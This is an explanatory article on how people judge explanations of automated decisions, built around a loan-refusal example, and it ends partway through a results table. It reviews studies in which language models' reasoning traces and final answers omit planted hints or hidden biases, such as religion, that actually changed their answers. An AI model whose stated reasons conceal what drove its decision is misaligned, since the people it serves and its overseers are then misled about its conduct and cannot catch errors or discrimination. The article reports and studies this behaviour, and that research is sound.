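# How people judge explanations of automated decisions, and how attitudes to computers affect their trust

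## What users are asked to judge

Banks, hospitals and employers use computer models to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions to their staff. Many of these models are built by machine learning, which means that a program fitted them to past cases and nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Even the people who built a model often cannot say why it produced a particular result. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to supply these reasons. In this field, an *explanation* is whatever a system or an added tool shows a user as the reason for a decision. Research on how people judge explanations draws on computer science, psychology, and older studies of pilots and plant operators who work with automatic controls.

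Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan, and a model scores her application and rejects it. The notice gives the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The applicant reads it to find out what went wrong. A clerk, who can overrule the model, reads it to decide whether the refusal should stand. Neither can see the model at work, so they have to rely on the stated reason, the file, and what they already believe about lending and computers.

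The wording of that notice comes from *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a policy statement in which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders how to give reasons for refusing credit. The bureau gave the example of an algorithm that rejects an applicant because of her profession. If the lender then cites her income, the bureau wrote, it has probably failed in its legal duty, even if it believes the real reason was broadly about future earnings, because US rules require reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered". An applicant with a modest salary could not detect the substitution from the notice and would have no reason to suspect it, because low income is an ordinary ground for refusing credit.

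In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a real case in which an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her by automated means. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court held that the person concerned must be able to understand the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Giving her the algorithm would not be enough. The court thought it might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

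### The forms an explanation can take

An explanation for a refusal can take forms other than a sentence on a notice. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) surveys most of them. Tools such as LIME and SHAP give each input a weight for or against the decision, so the clerk might see "existing debts" highlighted in red and "years in current job" in green. A saliency map colours the regions of an image that influenced the decision. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the result ("with €3,000 less debt, the model would have approved the loan"), which is close to what the European court suggested. An explanation by example shows similar past applicants and the model's decisions on them. Other systems display a rule, such as a limit on debt relative to income. A language model can also write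 a fluent paragraph of reasons, or show its *reasoning trace*, the text it generates before its answer.

Many of these explanations are *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces them after the decision. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the complicated model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained, and reports the simple model's weights. The simple model can approximate the complicated one poorly, and the clerk sees only the weights.

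### Two judgements about one sentence

Suppose the clerk reads "income insufficient" and nods. She may be accepting that the model refused this application because of income, or that the bank ought to refuse it. The two are easy to confuse because she might nod for either reason. But evidence for the first has to come from the model's computation, while the second depends on facts about the applicant.

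*Faithfulness*, which some researchers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's decision. *Plausibility* is how well the explanation fits what a person already believes would be a sensible reason. The clerk can judge plausibility just by reading the explanation, but to judge faithfulness she would need evidence about the model's behaviour, such as whether the decision changes when someone changes only the income figure. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the bureau's example, "insufficient income" was plausible but untrue, while "because of your profession" would have been true but rather odd. US rules require the lender to disclose the actual reason even where the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

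The simplest standard for judging a loan decision is repayment. A refusal is right if the applicant would have defaulted and wrong if she would have repaid. A bank could also ask whether the refusal was fair or followed its own policy, and the answers might differ. Nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because she never gets the loan. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) call tasks like this "hardly assessable", which they distinguish from being difficult. A maze is hard to solve, but anyone can check a solution, whereas a novice at chess can neither find the best move nor recognise it.

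Crossing the two judgements gives four situations, all of them refusals.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision (she would have defaulted) | The model refused because of her debts, and the notice names her debts. | The model refused because of her profession, and the notice names her income. |
| Wrong decision (she would have repaid) | The model refused because of her profession, and the notice names her profession. | The model refused because of her profession, and the notice names her income. |

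The worst combination is a wrong decision with an unfaithful explanation. The clerk could correct the error, but the notice gives low income as the reason for the refusal, so she checks the income, finds it modest and signs without looking further. The applicant appeals by arguing that her salary is high enough, or takes a second job and applies again, but neither step addresses the actual reason for the refusal.

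An unfaithful explanation of a correct decision is easy to overlook because it does no harm in this case. The harm comes in later cases, because the clerk concludes that the model weighs income much as she would and applies that belief to the next applicant, for whom it may matter. The false notice can also hide discrimination. The CFPB regards notices of refusal as a way to prevent and identify discrimination, but they can only do this if they name the factors the lender used.

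When a decision is wrong, a faithful explanation can help the clerk object to it, but only if the true reason looks like a bad one. A clerk might object to "refused for her profession", for example. But if the model refused because the file records an earlier default that belongs to another person of the same name, the notice would be faithful and entirely plausible, and the clerk would still have to check the file to catch the mistake. A right decision with a faithful explanation is the least risky combination, though a clerk who finds the true reason strange may overrule a sound refusal.

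The table simplifies, since a notice can name one of the three factors that mattered and leave out the other two. Researchers have often failed to distinguish its rows from its columns. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative user studies from 2015 to 2019. Fifteen measured whether participants found the model trustworthy. Of the 17 that involved explanations, three measured whether participants found the explanation trustworthy, and only two of the 21 varied how faithful the explanation was. The review is old and covers a handful of conferences and journals, so it doesn't show current practice, but it does mean that much of the early evidence on "trust and explanations" is about trust in the model and doesn't show whether users notice a false explanation.

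### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, gave the definition of trust that much later work uses. *Trust* is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. *Reliance* is what the person does, which in the loan case is whether the clerk lets the refusal stand. Lee and See took the distinction from a psychological model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, so a clerk with forty files and one afternoon may follow a loan model she distrusts. Another clerk may overrule a model she trusts because she has more confidence in her own judgement of borrowers.

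Questionnaires about trust and records of behaviour can therefore give different results. Rezaeian and colleagues describe an earlier study of sales prediction in which SHAP explanations made participants' decisions more accurate and changed how far they followed the system, but did not significantly affect the trust they reported.

*Overreliance* is following the system when it is wrong. Lee and See give two examples from transport. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. The opposite mistake is rejecting a system that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

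Lee and See describe well-placed trust in three ways. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. It has good resolution if it changes when the system's ability changes, so that a bank clerk would trust a much worse version of the model less. It is specific if it attaches to particular functions, so the clerk might trust the model with salaried applicants but doubt it with the self-employed. An explanation could help with any of these if it gives real information about the model.

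Two clerks who read the same notice may start with different levels of trust in the system. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later review also titled *Trust in automation*, sorted the sources of such differences into three layers, drawing on 127 experiments published between 2002 and 2013. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It varies with age, gender, culture and personality, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. *Situational trust* depends on the setting and on the person's state at the time, including self-confidence. *Learned trust* comes from knowledge of the particular system. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, it has an initial part, which exists before any use, and a dynamic part, which forms during use. What colleagues told the clerk about the loan model contributes to her initial trust, and the refusal she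 later found to be a mistake contributes to her dynamic trust.

Attitudes to technology, meaning a person's lasting like, dislike or fear of computers or AI, belong in the dispositional layer, though this placement comes more from later authors than from Hoff and Bashir. Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, take it from Kraus's extension of the model, in which general attitudes to technology help to form the tendency to trust automation. *Remotely seeing is believing* mentions a related proposal, that "faith in technology" is a belief that comes before trust. An attitude still differs from a tendency to trust, since a clerk may dislike computers and yet expect them to be accurate. Miller and colleagues treat an attitude as an evaluation of an object, which new information can shift, and a trait as a more stable way of responding. Because an explanation can change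 how the clerk feels about the system, researchers who want to separate her attitude from the explanation's effect have to measure the attitude beforehand, usually by questionnaire.

### Why more trust is the wrong target

Much of the interest in explanations comes from the belief that they produce trust. Sadeghi and colleagues quote this belief as the "explainability-trust hypothesis": "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." The reasoning is that people have a reason to trust a system if they understand how it reaches its outputs and the explanation fits their idea of a good decision. The second condition only requires the explanation to be plausible, so the false notice about income meets it.

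The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Some studies summarised by Sadeghi and colleagues found no significant link between explanations and trust, some found that trust rose with seemingly random or empty explanations, and others found that explanations helped people spot a system's failures. Rezaeian and colleagues asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast tissue images with the help of an AI system that was 81% accurate, and added information at each stage. More explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. This is weak evidence about the effect of giving reasons, because the added information consisted of probabilities and tumour locations. Every clinician also went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue.

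Even if the hypothesis were true, a bank should not be satisfied with it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a clerk handles 100 applications using a model that is right on 80 of them, and whenever she overrules the model she reverses its decision. Without explanations, she follows it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and makes 62 correct decisions: 56 by following right answers and 6 by reversing wrong ones. Explanations then raise her trust, and she follows the model 90% of the time, again regardless of whether it is right, which gives her 74 correct decisions. More trust helps with this model, but with one that is right on only 40 applications, the same rise would reduce her correct decisions from 46 to 42. If the explanations had instead helped her tell the better model's errors from its successes, so that she followed 72 of its right answers and only 4 of its wrong ones,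 she would have made 88 correct decisions. Her bank could not tell which of these had happened from a questionnaire that records a rise in trust.

Lee and See advise designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." According to *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), people who overestimate a system may watch it less closely, and people who underestimate it may disregard valid outputs.

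Sadeghi and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's trust in a classifier that is no better than chance. They told 162 participants that a system called SAL3 would help them sort items into one of two classes, but SAL3 chose at random and was wrong half the time. Each participant made a prediction, saw SAL3's, and then kept or changed their own. One group saw only SAL3's prediction, while the other also saw an explanation that the researchers had created to justify it, whether it was right or wrong. The group with explanations switched to SAL3's answer significantly more often, felt more confident in their final answers and reported more trust. On tasks that people cannot easily check, explanations can therefore raise both trust and reliance when neither is deserved. The comparison group saw no explanation, so the experiment does not show whether participants would have responded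 differently to a faithful one.

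## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

To study whether people can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, researchers need examples of both, and they have to know which is which before they recruit anybody. As Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation directly. Researchers can instead check a prediction that follows from it. For example, if a bank's model refused an applicant because of her missed payments, it should approve the same application without them. In most tests of faithfulness, the tester changes something, runs the model again, and compares the result with what the explanation implies.

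### Removing inputs and rerunning the model

Suppose the bank's model is simple enough to write down:

Score = 2 × missed payments + job changes − units of savings

The model refuses anyone who scores 3 or more. An applicant has 2 missed payments, 1 job change and 1 unit of savings, so she scores 4 and the model refuses her. The notice could give either her missed payments or her job change as the reason. A clerk might accept either, since lenders worry about unstable employment.

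To test the two notices, the bank can set the named input to zero and rerun the model. It can also keep the named input and set all the others to zero.

| Version of the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 + 1 − 1 = 4 | Refuse |
| Missed payments removed | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | Approve |
| Job change removed | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 | Refuse |
| Only missed payments kept | 4 | Refuse |
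| Only job change kept | 1 | Approve |

The missed payments were necessary for the refusal and enough to cause it by themselves. The job change was neither necessary nor sufficient. It added a point to the score, so a list of everything the model used should include it. However, a notice that gave it as the reason for the refusal would be plausible but wrong.

Deleting one input at a time can mislead when an applicant has two problems and either is enough for a refusal. Suppose an applicant with 2 missed payments, 4 job changes and 1 unit of savings scores 7. Without the missed payments he scores 3, and the model still refuses him. Without the job changes he also scores 3. A tester would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both lowers the score to −1. Keeping one input at a time avoids this mistake, because the missed payments alone score 4, as do the job changes, and 4 is enough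 for a refusal.

"Removing" an input is also less neutral than it sounds. If a tester sets the first applicant's savings to zero, the model still uses that input. It scores her as someone with no savings, and her score rises to 5. The tester could substitute the average applicant's savings, but that answers a slightly different question and may give a different result.

The more serious problem with real models is that deleting inputs creates applicants who could not exist. A credit file might hold both the number of missed payments and the date of the last one. If the tester deletes the number and leaves the date, the file contradicts itself. The formula above would still return a sensible score, but a machine-learned model may not have been trained on any such file, so its output may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones. Keeping only one input makes this problem worse because it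 blanks almost the whole file.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that an earlier editing method produced medically inconsistent records of breast cancer patients. They instead compared pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. This keeps the inputs realistic, but when two features differ, the tester can't tell which one changed the decision.

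The same method works on text, with some extra care. Karvonen and colleagues give an example in which the language model Gemma-3-27B said that a function in a short piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned 2 to 11. They suspected that the names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 when the names were changed to "a" and "b". They needed the repetitions because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. For their evaluation, they also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, and behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a heroine's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a small rewording of the request for a story.

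### Agreement with a simpler model

LIME, the tool that explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to it, comes with its own measure of fidelity. Galinkin (2022) sets out the calculation in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, obtains the real model's output for each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

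L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the real model, π is the neighbourhood of the application, L measures how badly *g* reproduces the outputs of *f* in that neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

The rate at which a simple rule agrees with a model means little until it is compared with the rate for a rule that uses no information. In the loan case, raising each of the first applicant's three figures by one, lowering it by one or leaving it the same gives 27 similar applications, of which the formula refuses 20. A rule that refused everybody would therefore agree with the formula on 20. The rule "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" agrees on 23. "Refuse anyone who has changed jobs" agrees on 19, or 70%, which is one fewer than refusing everybody.

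Even high agreement doesn't show that the simple model uses the same factors as the original. If nearly everyone in a certain profession earns little, a rule about income will reproduce the decisions of a model that uses only profession. LIME can break the link between income and profession by altering each input separately, but this again tests the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a surgeon who earns the minimum wage.

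Galinkin's review describes two more faults in methods like LIME: they can give noticeably different explanations for nearly identical inputs, and a designer can build a model so that they produce pleasing explanations that hide what the model does. The review is from 2022 and covers only LIME, SHAP and one method for images, but both faults matter to anyone who uses LIME's output as the "faithful" explanation in a user study.

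### Randomising the model's weights

If an explanation describes a particular model, it should change when someone replaces that model with a very different one. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights with random numbers and recomputed the coloured maps that are supposed to show which parts of the image mattered. Some methods produced quite different maps, but those from Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers of the model. These maps still traced the outline of the object, so they depended more on the picture than on what the model had learned.

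Suppose a tester changes the loan model's weights so that the score is 4 × job changes − savings. The first applicant scores 3, and the model still refuses her. But without the job change she would score −1, and her missed payments no longer affect the score. If the explanation tool still highlights her missed payments, its explanation isn't faithful to the new model.

The test can show that an explanation is unfaithful but can't prove that it is faithful, because an explanation might change along with the weights and be wrong both times. The test also requires access to the weights, which customers of a commercial language model don't have.

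### Planting a cue in a language model's question

A language model gives its reasons as free text, which can leave out an influence that nobody thought to look for. Researchers get around this by planting a cue that points to a particular answer, checking whether the answer changes, and then looking for the cue in the *reasoning trace*, which this literature usually calls the chain of thought.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies, including an early test of faithfulness by Turpin and colleagues (2023). Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. Models picked up the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it led to wrong answers. In their explanations, they never mentioned the ordering and instead argued in detail for the wrong answers.

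Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young repeated the design with 12 models whose weights are publicly available.

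1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning trace gives the hint as a reason.

The third step matters because a trace that omits a hint the model ignored omits nothing important. Young obtained 10,276 switched answers from 498 questions, and the trace gave the hint as a reason in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size had little to do with it. The kind of hint mattered more. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinions, and 35.5% for hints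 that the model had chosen the answer before. Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, so a few of the switches may be due to chance.

Many products show users only the final answer and its short justification. Young searched models' reasoning traces and final answers for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognised, but a word search is weak evidence for this, because a final answer is short and leaves out most of the trace. Whatever the reason for the gap, users who see only the final answer miss the information.

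### Why the published rates disagree

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39% of the time in the study by Chen and colleagues and 74.8% of the time in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that his criterion for disclosure was looser.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the same 10,276 traces in three ways to test how much the criterion alone affects the measured rate of disclosure. A search for set phrases found disclosure in 74.4% of traces. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces that the search had not flagged raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace and found disclosure in 69.7%, the figure reported above.

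The gap was widest when the hint was a professor's opinion. The phrase search with the panel found disclosure in 97.3% of these traces, and Sonnet found it in 53.9%. A trace might begin "The professor says C, but let me work it out" and then reach C by an argument that the model would not have produced without the hint. A phrase search counts this as disclosure because the trace mentions the professor. Sonnet had instructions to check whether the answer depended on the hint, so it could reject the same trace. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other. Young did not check any of the methods against human labels, so the data don't show which one is right.

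Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models and found that they mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This is much lower than Young's rates, but the figures aren't comparable because Mehta included trials in which the hint had no effect. In a more useful control experiment, he told models to look for hints and report them. They did so every time, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. The true rate of false reports could be lower, because he searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and may have counted replies like "I notice no hints here". Still, mentioning a cue in a trace doesn't prove that the cue had any influence.

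### When a trace leaves out a cause

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a more basic objection to cue-planting tests. They question whether leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful. A language model's computation runs through many parts at once, and any readable account must leave most of it out. In their view, a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes.

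Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models. At least 80% of the traces behind switched answers did not mention the hint. They then ran two other tests on the same traces, one that alters the trace and one that alters the model. *CASE* (2026) sorts such tests by whether the tester alters the question, the trace or the model.

In the first test they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had mattered to it. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful traces, and in one setting it changed for 60%. In the other test they trained the model to unlearn a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

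They also gave the models more attempts. A small Gemma model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 tries, which suggests that it could have disclosed the hint but often didn't. Extra attempts made almost no difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or data tags. Finally, they attached traces influenced by the professor hint to the original question without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely even though these traces never named the hint, so the traces carried some of its influence.

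The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of hints was inaccurate. It caught only 31% of real mentions, and only 36% of those it flagged were real. These errors probably don't invalidate the argument, because they repeated the trace and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

The argument depends on what one wants from an explanation. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. A hint that changed the answer is such a factor, so a trace that omits it is unfaithful. They also list sound reasoning as a condition, but concede that it isn't strictly required. Requiring it would be odd, because a faithful account of a bad argument will contain that bad argument. Replacing the trace with dots tests something different,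 namely whether the text affected the answer. Suppose a model writes three paragraphs about an applicant's debts because of her religion, and then refuses her on the basis of those paragraphs. The text affected the decision, but she can't learn from it that her religion led to the refusal. For notices to applicants, the stricter standard of Barez and colleagues is therefore the right one.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, as well as on job and university applications. Their program made pairs of applications that differed in a single attribute, then looked for attributes that shifted the decisions but were rarely cited as a reason in the models' written reasoning. In one comparison, a single sentence about the applicant's religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve members of minority religions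 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, the reason given for refusing one applicant was an insurmountable debt-to-income ratio, while the reason given for approving the other was that good credit outweighed that ratio.

The effect is small, and about a third of the biases that the program detected across all tasks had confidence intervals that included zero. Some of the invented applicants were also implausible. But the study tests a kind of influence that a bank would need to know about, unlike a professor's opinion on the right answer, which few loan applications include.

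Automatic measures can also give conflicting results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a trial of several measures on two models whose order of faithfulness was known from how openly their traces mentioned cues. Every measure distinguished the models, but one ranked them in the wrong order. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), existing measures capture different facets of faithfulness, and training a model to score better on one may not improve its scores on the others. A user study that describes its explanations as "faithful" should therefore name the test they passed.

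### Using the explanation to predict other decisions

Mayne and colleagues take a more general approach, which doesn't require the tester to guess the hidden cause. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer sees one case and the model's answer, and then predicts its answer to a second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

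(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have added 6 of the 20 missing percentage points, or 30%. Including the baseline in the formula deals with the problem of the rule that refuses everybody.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from areas such as health and business, the models' explanations of their own answers achieved between 11.0% and 36.5% of the possible improvement in observers' predictions. They also helped observers more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. But in roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve,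 citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The observers here were language models, so the results don't show how much people would gain. They are still consistent with the cue-planting results, because an explanation can be informative about most cases and omit the factor that decided a particular one.

### Why reading one explanation isn't enough

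Readers who have only the text of an explanation cannot tell whether it is faithful, because faithfulness is a relation between the text and the model. For example, the original loan model and the one with swapped weights both refuse the first applicant. If both send her a notice that says "missed payments", the notice is faithful to the original model but false of the other, which ignores missed payments. Her file, the decision and the notice are the same in both cases, so she cannot tell from them which model refused her. An expert in lending could not tell either, and would know only that missed payments are a sensible ground for refusal.

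An attentive reader can detect some unfaithful explanations from the text alone, but not all of them. If a notice says that the bank refused the applicant because she scored 2 and the limit is 3, it can't be a full account of the decision. Barez and colleagues describe a similar fault in language models, where a reasoning trace may work out the long side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. They also list failures that don't show in the text. Only rerunning the model with a changed question reveals that a planted cue drove its answer. Other failures can be detected only by examining the model's internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near those two, but it gave a coherent description of carrying digits the way schoolchildren do.

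An explanation can also seem contradictory and still be faithful to the model. "Refused because your savings are too high" could be true if a programmer had typed a plus sign where the formula needs a minus. A reader who dismissed it as nonsense would be rejecting a faithful explanation of a broken model, which is the kind the bank most needs to hear about.

A clerk who sees many files can sometimes test an explanation, though an applicant with only one file can't. If "missed payments" is the true reason for refusals, applicants who have paid on time but otherwise resemble the refused ones should get their loans, and the clerk can look for them. This is the deletion test with real applicants in place of edited ones. But the files must contain closely matched applicants, and the test is less reliable when two inputs usually go together, as profession and income do. It will also miss small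 influences. With an effect of 3.7 percentage points, even a clerk with 100 matched pairs would expect a difference of only about four approvals, and she would have no reason to attribute it to religion.

Even when the clerk succeeds, her evidence comes from the model's decisions, and the explanations only help her decide what to look for. So the argument holds in a narrower form, which is that a person can sometimes rule out a single explanation by reading it but can't confirm it that way. She may still have good reason to believe it if the bank has tested its explanation tool on a thousand files and told her how often it was right, but then she is relying on the bank's test.

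*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that people's ratings of faithfulness may be unsound, because people can't see enough of what happens inside a language model to judge. If a researcher shows participants one explanation at a time, with no other evidence about the model, and asks how faithful it is, they will mostly judge how plausible it is.

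## Comparing good explanations with deliberately bad ones

To find out whether people recognise bad explanations, a researcher has to produce some, and how she produces them largely determines what she can find. In the previous section's example, the bank's model refused an applicant because of her missed payments. The researcher could replace the true notice with a bad one in at least four ways.

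| What the researcher does | What the notice reads | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the information | "Refused because your application did not meet our requirements" | It is true of every refusal |
| Draws a reason at random | "Refused because your surname has seven letters" | It is false, and no lender would think it relevant |
| Takes a reason from another model | "Refused because of your job change" | It is true of the other model and false of this one |
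| Chooses a reason that readers approve of | "Refused because of your low income" | It is false, though lenders often refuse people for it |

A study would probably conclude that people recognise bad explanations if it used only the surname notice, and that they don't if it used only the income notice. The two notices are equally false, and the clerks could be equally careful readers in either case. A clerk needs to know something about lending to object to the surname notice, but nothing about the model.

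### Empty reasons

The idea of giving people empty reasons comes from social psychology. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports three field experiments on whether people attend to the meaning of what others say to them. In the best known, an experimenter asked people at a copying machine to let them use it first. Some people heard a real reason, some heard none, and some heard "placebic" information, which has the form of a reason but tells the listener nothing. "Because I have to make copies" would be an example, since that is why anyone uses a copying machine.

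Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, summarise the results of Langer and colleagues. People agreed significantly less often when they heard no reason, and the empty reason worked almost as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues attributed this to a habit of complying when given any reason. The effect disappeared when agreeing would have inconvenienced people more. They then considered the reason itself, and an informative one persuaded them more often than an empty one.

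*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) later questioned how mindless people are in these situations. It reports four studies that used the same method, three of them at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, compliance depended on what information the experimenter gave, so people must have taken in at least some of it.

A clerk who signs a wrong loan refusal has made a mistake, whereas someone who lets a stranger go first in a queue for an empty reason has not, because the request has no correct answer. An empty loan notice makes no claim about how the model reached its decision, so it can't misrepresent that process. Comparing an empty notice with a real explanation therefore tests whether readers want information, but not whether they could spot false information.

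The finding about large requests matters more for loans. A clerk with forty files to review may treat each notice like a small request and accept it because it includes a reason. An applicant who was refused the loan will read the same notice more carefully. Many experiments pay participants a small sum to look at a series of decisions that don't affect them, so their position is closer to the clerk's than the applicant's.

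Empty reasons have sometimes raised trust in computers too, as noted in the first section. A study of comfort with technology, discussed in a later section, includes a placebic condition.

### Random words

In *Trust in automated decision making*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Papenmeier (2019) expected the copying-machine result to hold for software, so that any explanation would raise trust and a senseless one would raise it as much as a true one. Papenmeier asked participants to imagine that they moderated the social media pages of a youth television channel. They first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets with the help of a classifier. The second set was in fact the same tweets in a new order, so a participant who changed a label probably did so because of the classifier.

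The 286 participants who gave valid data were in nine groups, one for each combination of three classifiers and three explanation conditions. One classifier, a neural network, was right about 97% of tweets. Another was right about 76%, because the researchers gave every word equal weight for or against a tweet. They trained the third on reversed labels, so it was right only 3% of the time. Some participants saw only the classifier's decision. Others also saw four coloured words in each tweet, which were words that had driven the decision in the faithful version and randomly chosen words in the unfaithful version.

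The researchers checked the difference by deleting everything except the coloured words and running the classifier again. The most accurate classifier made the same decision for 98% of tweets when they kept the words from the faithful explanations, and for 74% when they kept the words from the random ones.

The 74% figure shows that the random words were often informative. Half the tweets were offensive, so guessing would have matched about half the decisions, and four words out of roughly fourteen will sometimes include the one that mattered. In one set of tweets, the random words reproduced 14 of the 15 decisions. Only two people in the random group for this classifier saw that set, but the "unfaithful" condition still contained a fair number of accurate explanations.

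After the task, participants rated their trust on a questionnaire with a five-point scale.

| Classifier | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 97% of the time | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Right 76% of the time | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Right 3% of the time | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and no explanation raised trust. With the 76% classifier, random words reduced trust and faithful words left it unchanged. With the 97% classifier, both kinds reduced it equally. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that users who see only correct decisions assume the system reasons as they do, until the coloured words show a statistical pattern that makes little sense to a person.

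The answers about understanding are consistent with this suggestion. Participants rated how confident they were that they understood the system's decisions, its reasons and the important factors. With the 97% classifier, those who saw only labels and no reasons were at least as confident as those who saw the faithful words, scoring 4.1 out of 5 against 3.9.

### Following the classifier's mistakes

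Participants' behaviour seems to contradict what they reported. With the 97% classifier, those who saw faithful words switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one at a rate of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for those who saw random words and 0.06 for those who saw no explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues report that the difference between 0.36 and 0.06 is significant. Faithful explanations seem to make people more likely to follow a good system when it is wrong.

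The counts in the Papenmeier thesis make this much less convincing, because the three rates come from four, two and one changed answers. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes at most one mistake in 15 tweets, and 16 of the 30 people in the faithful group never saw it make one. Others had already labelled the misclassified tweet wrongly, so they had no correct answer to change.

| Advice that contradicted the participant's first answer | Accepted with faithful words | Accepted with random words | Accepted with no explanation |
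|---|---|---|---|
| 97% classifier, wrong advice | 4 of 11 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 17 |
| 76% classifier, wrong advice | 10 of 86 | 9 of 84 | 7 of 76 |
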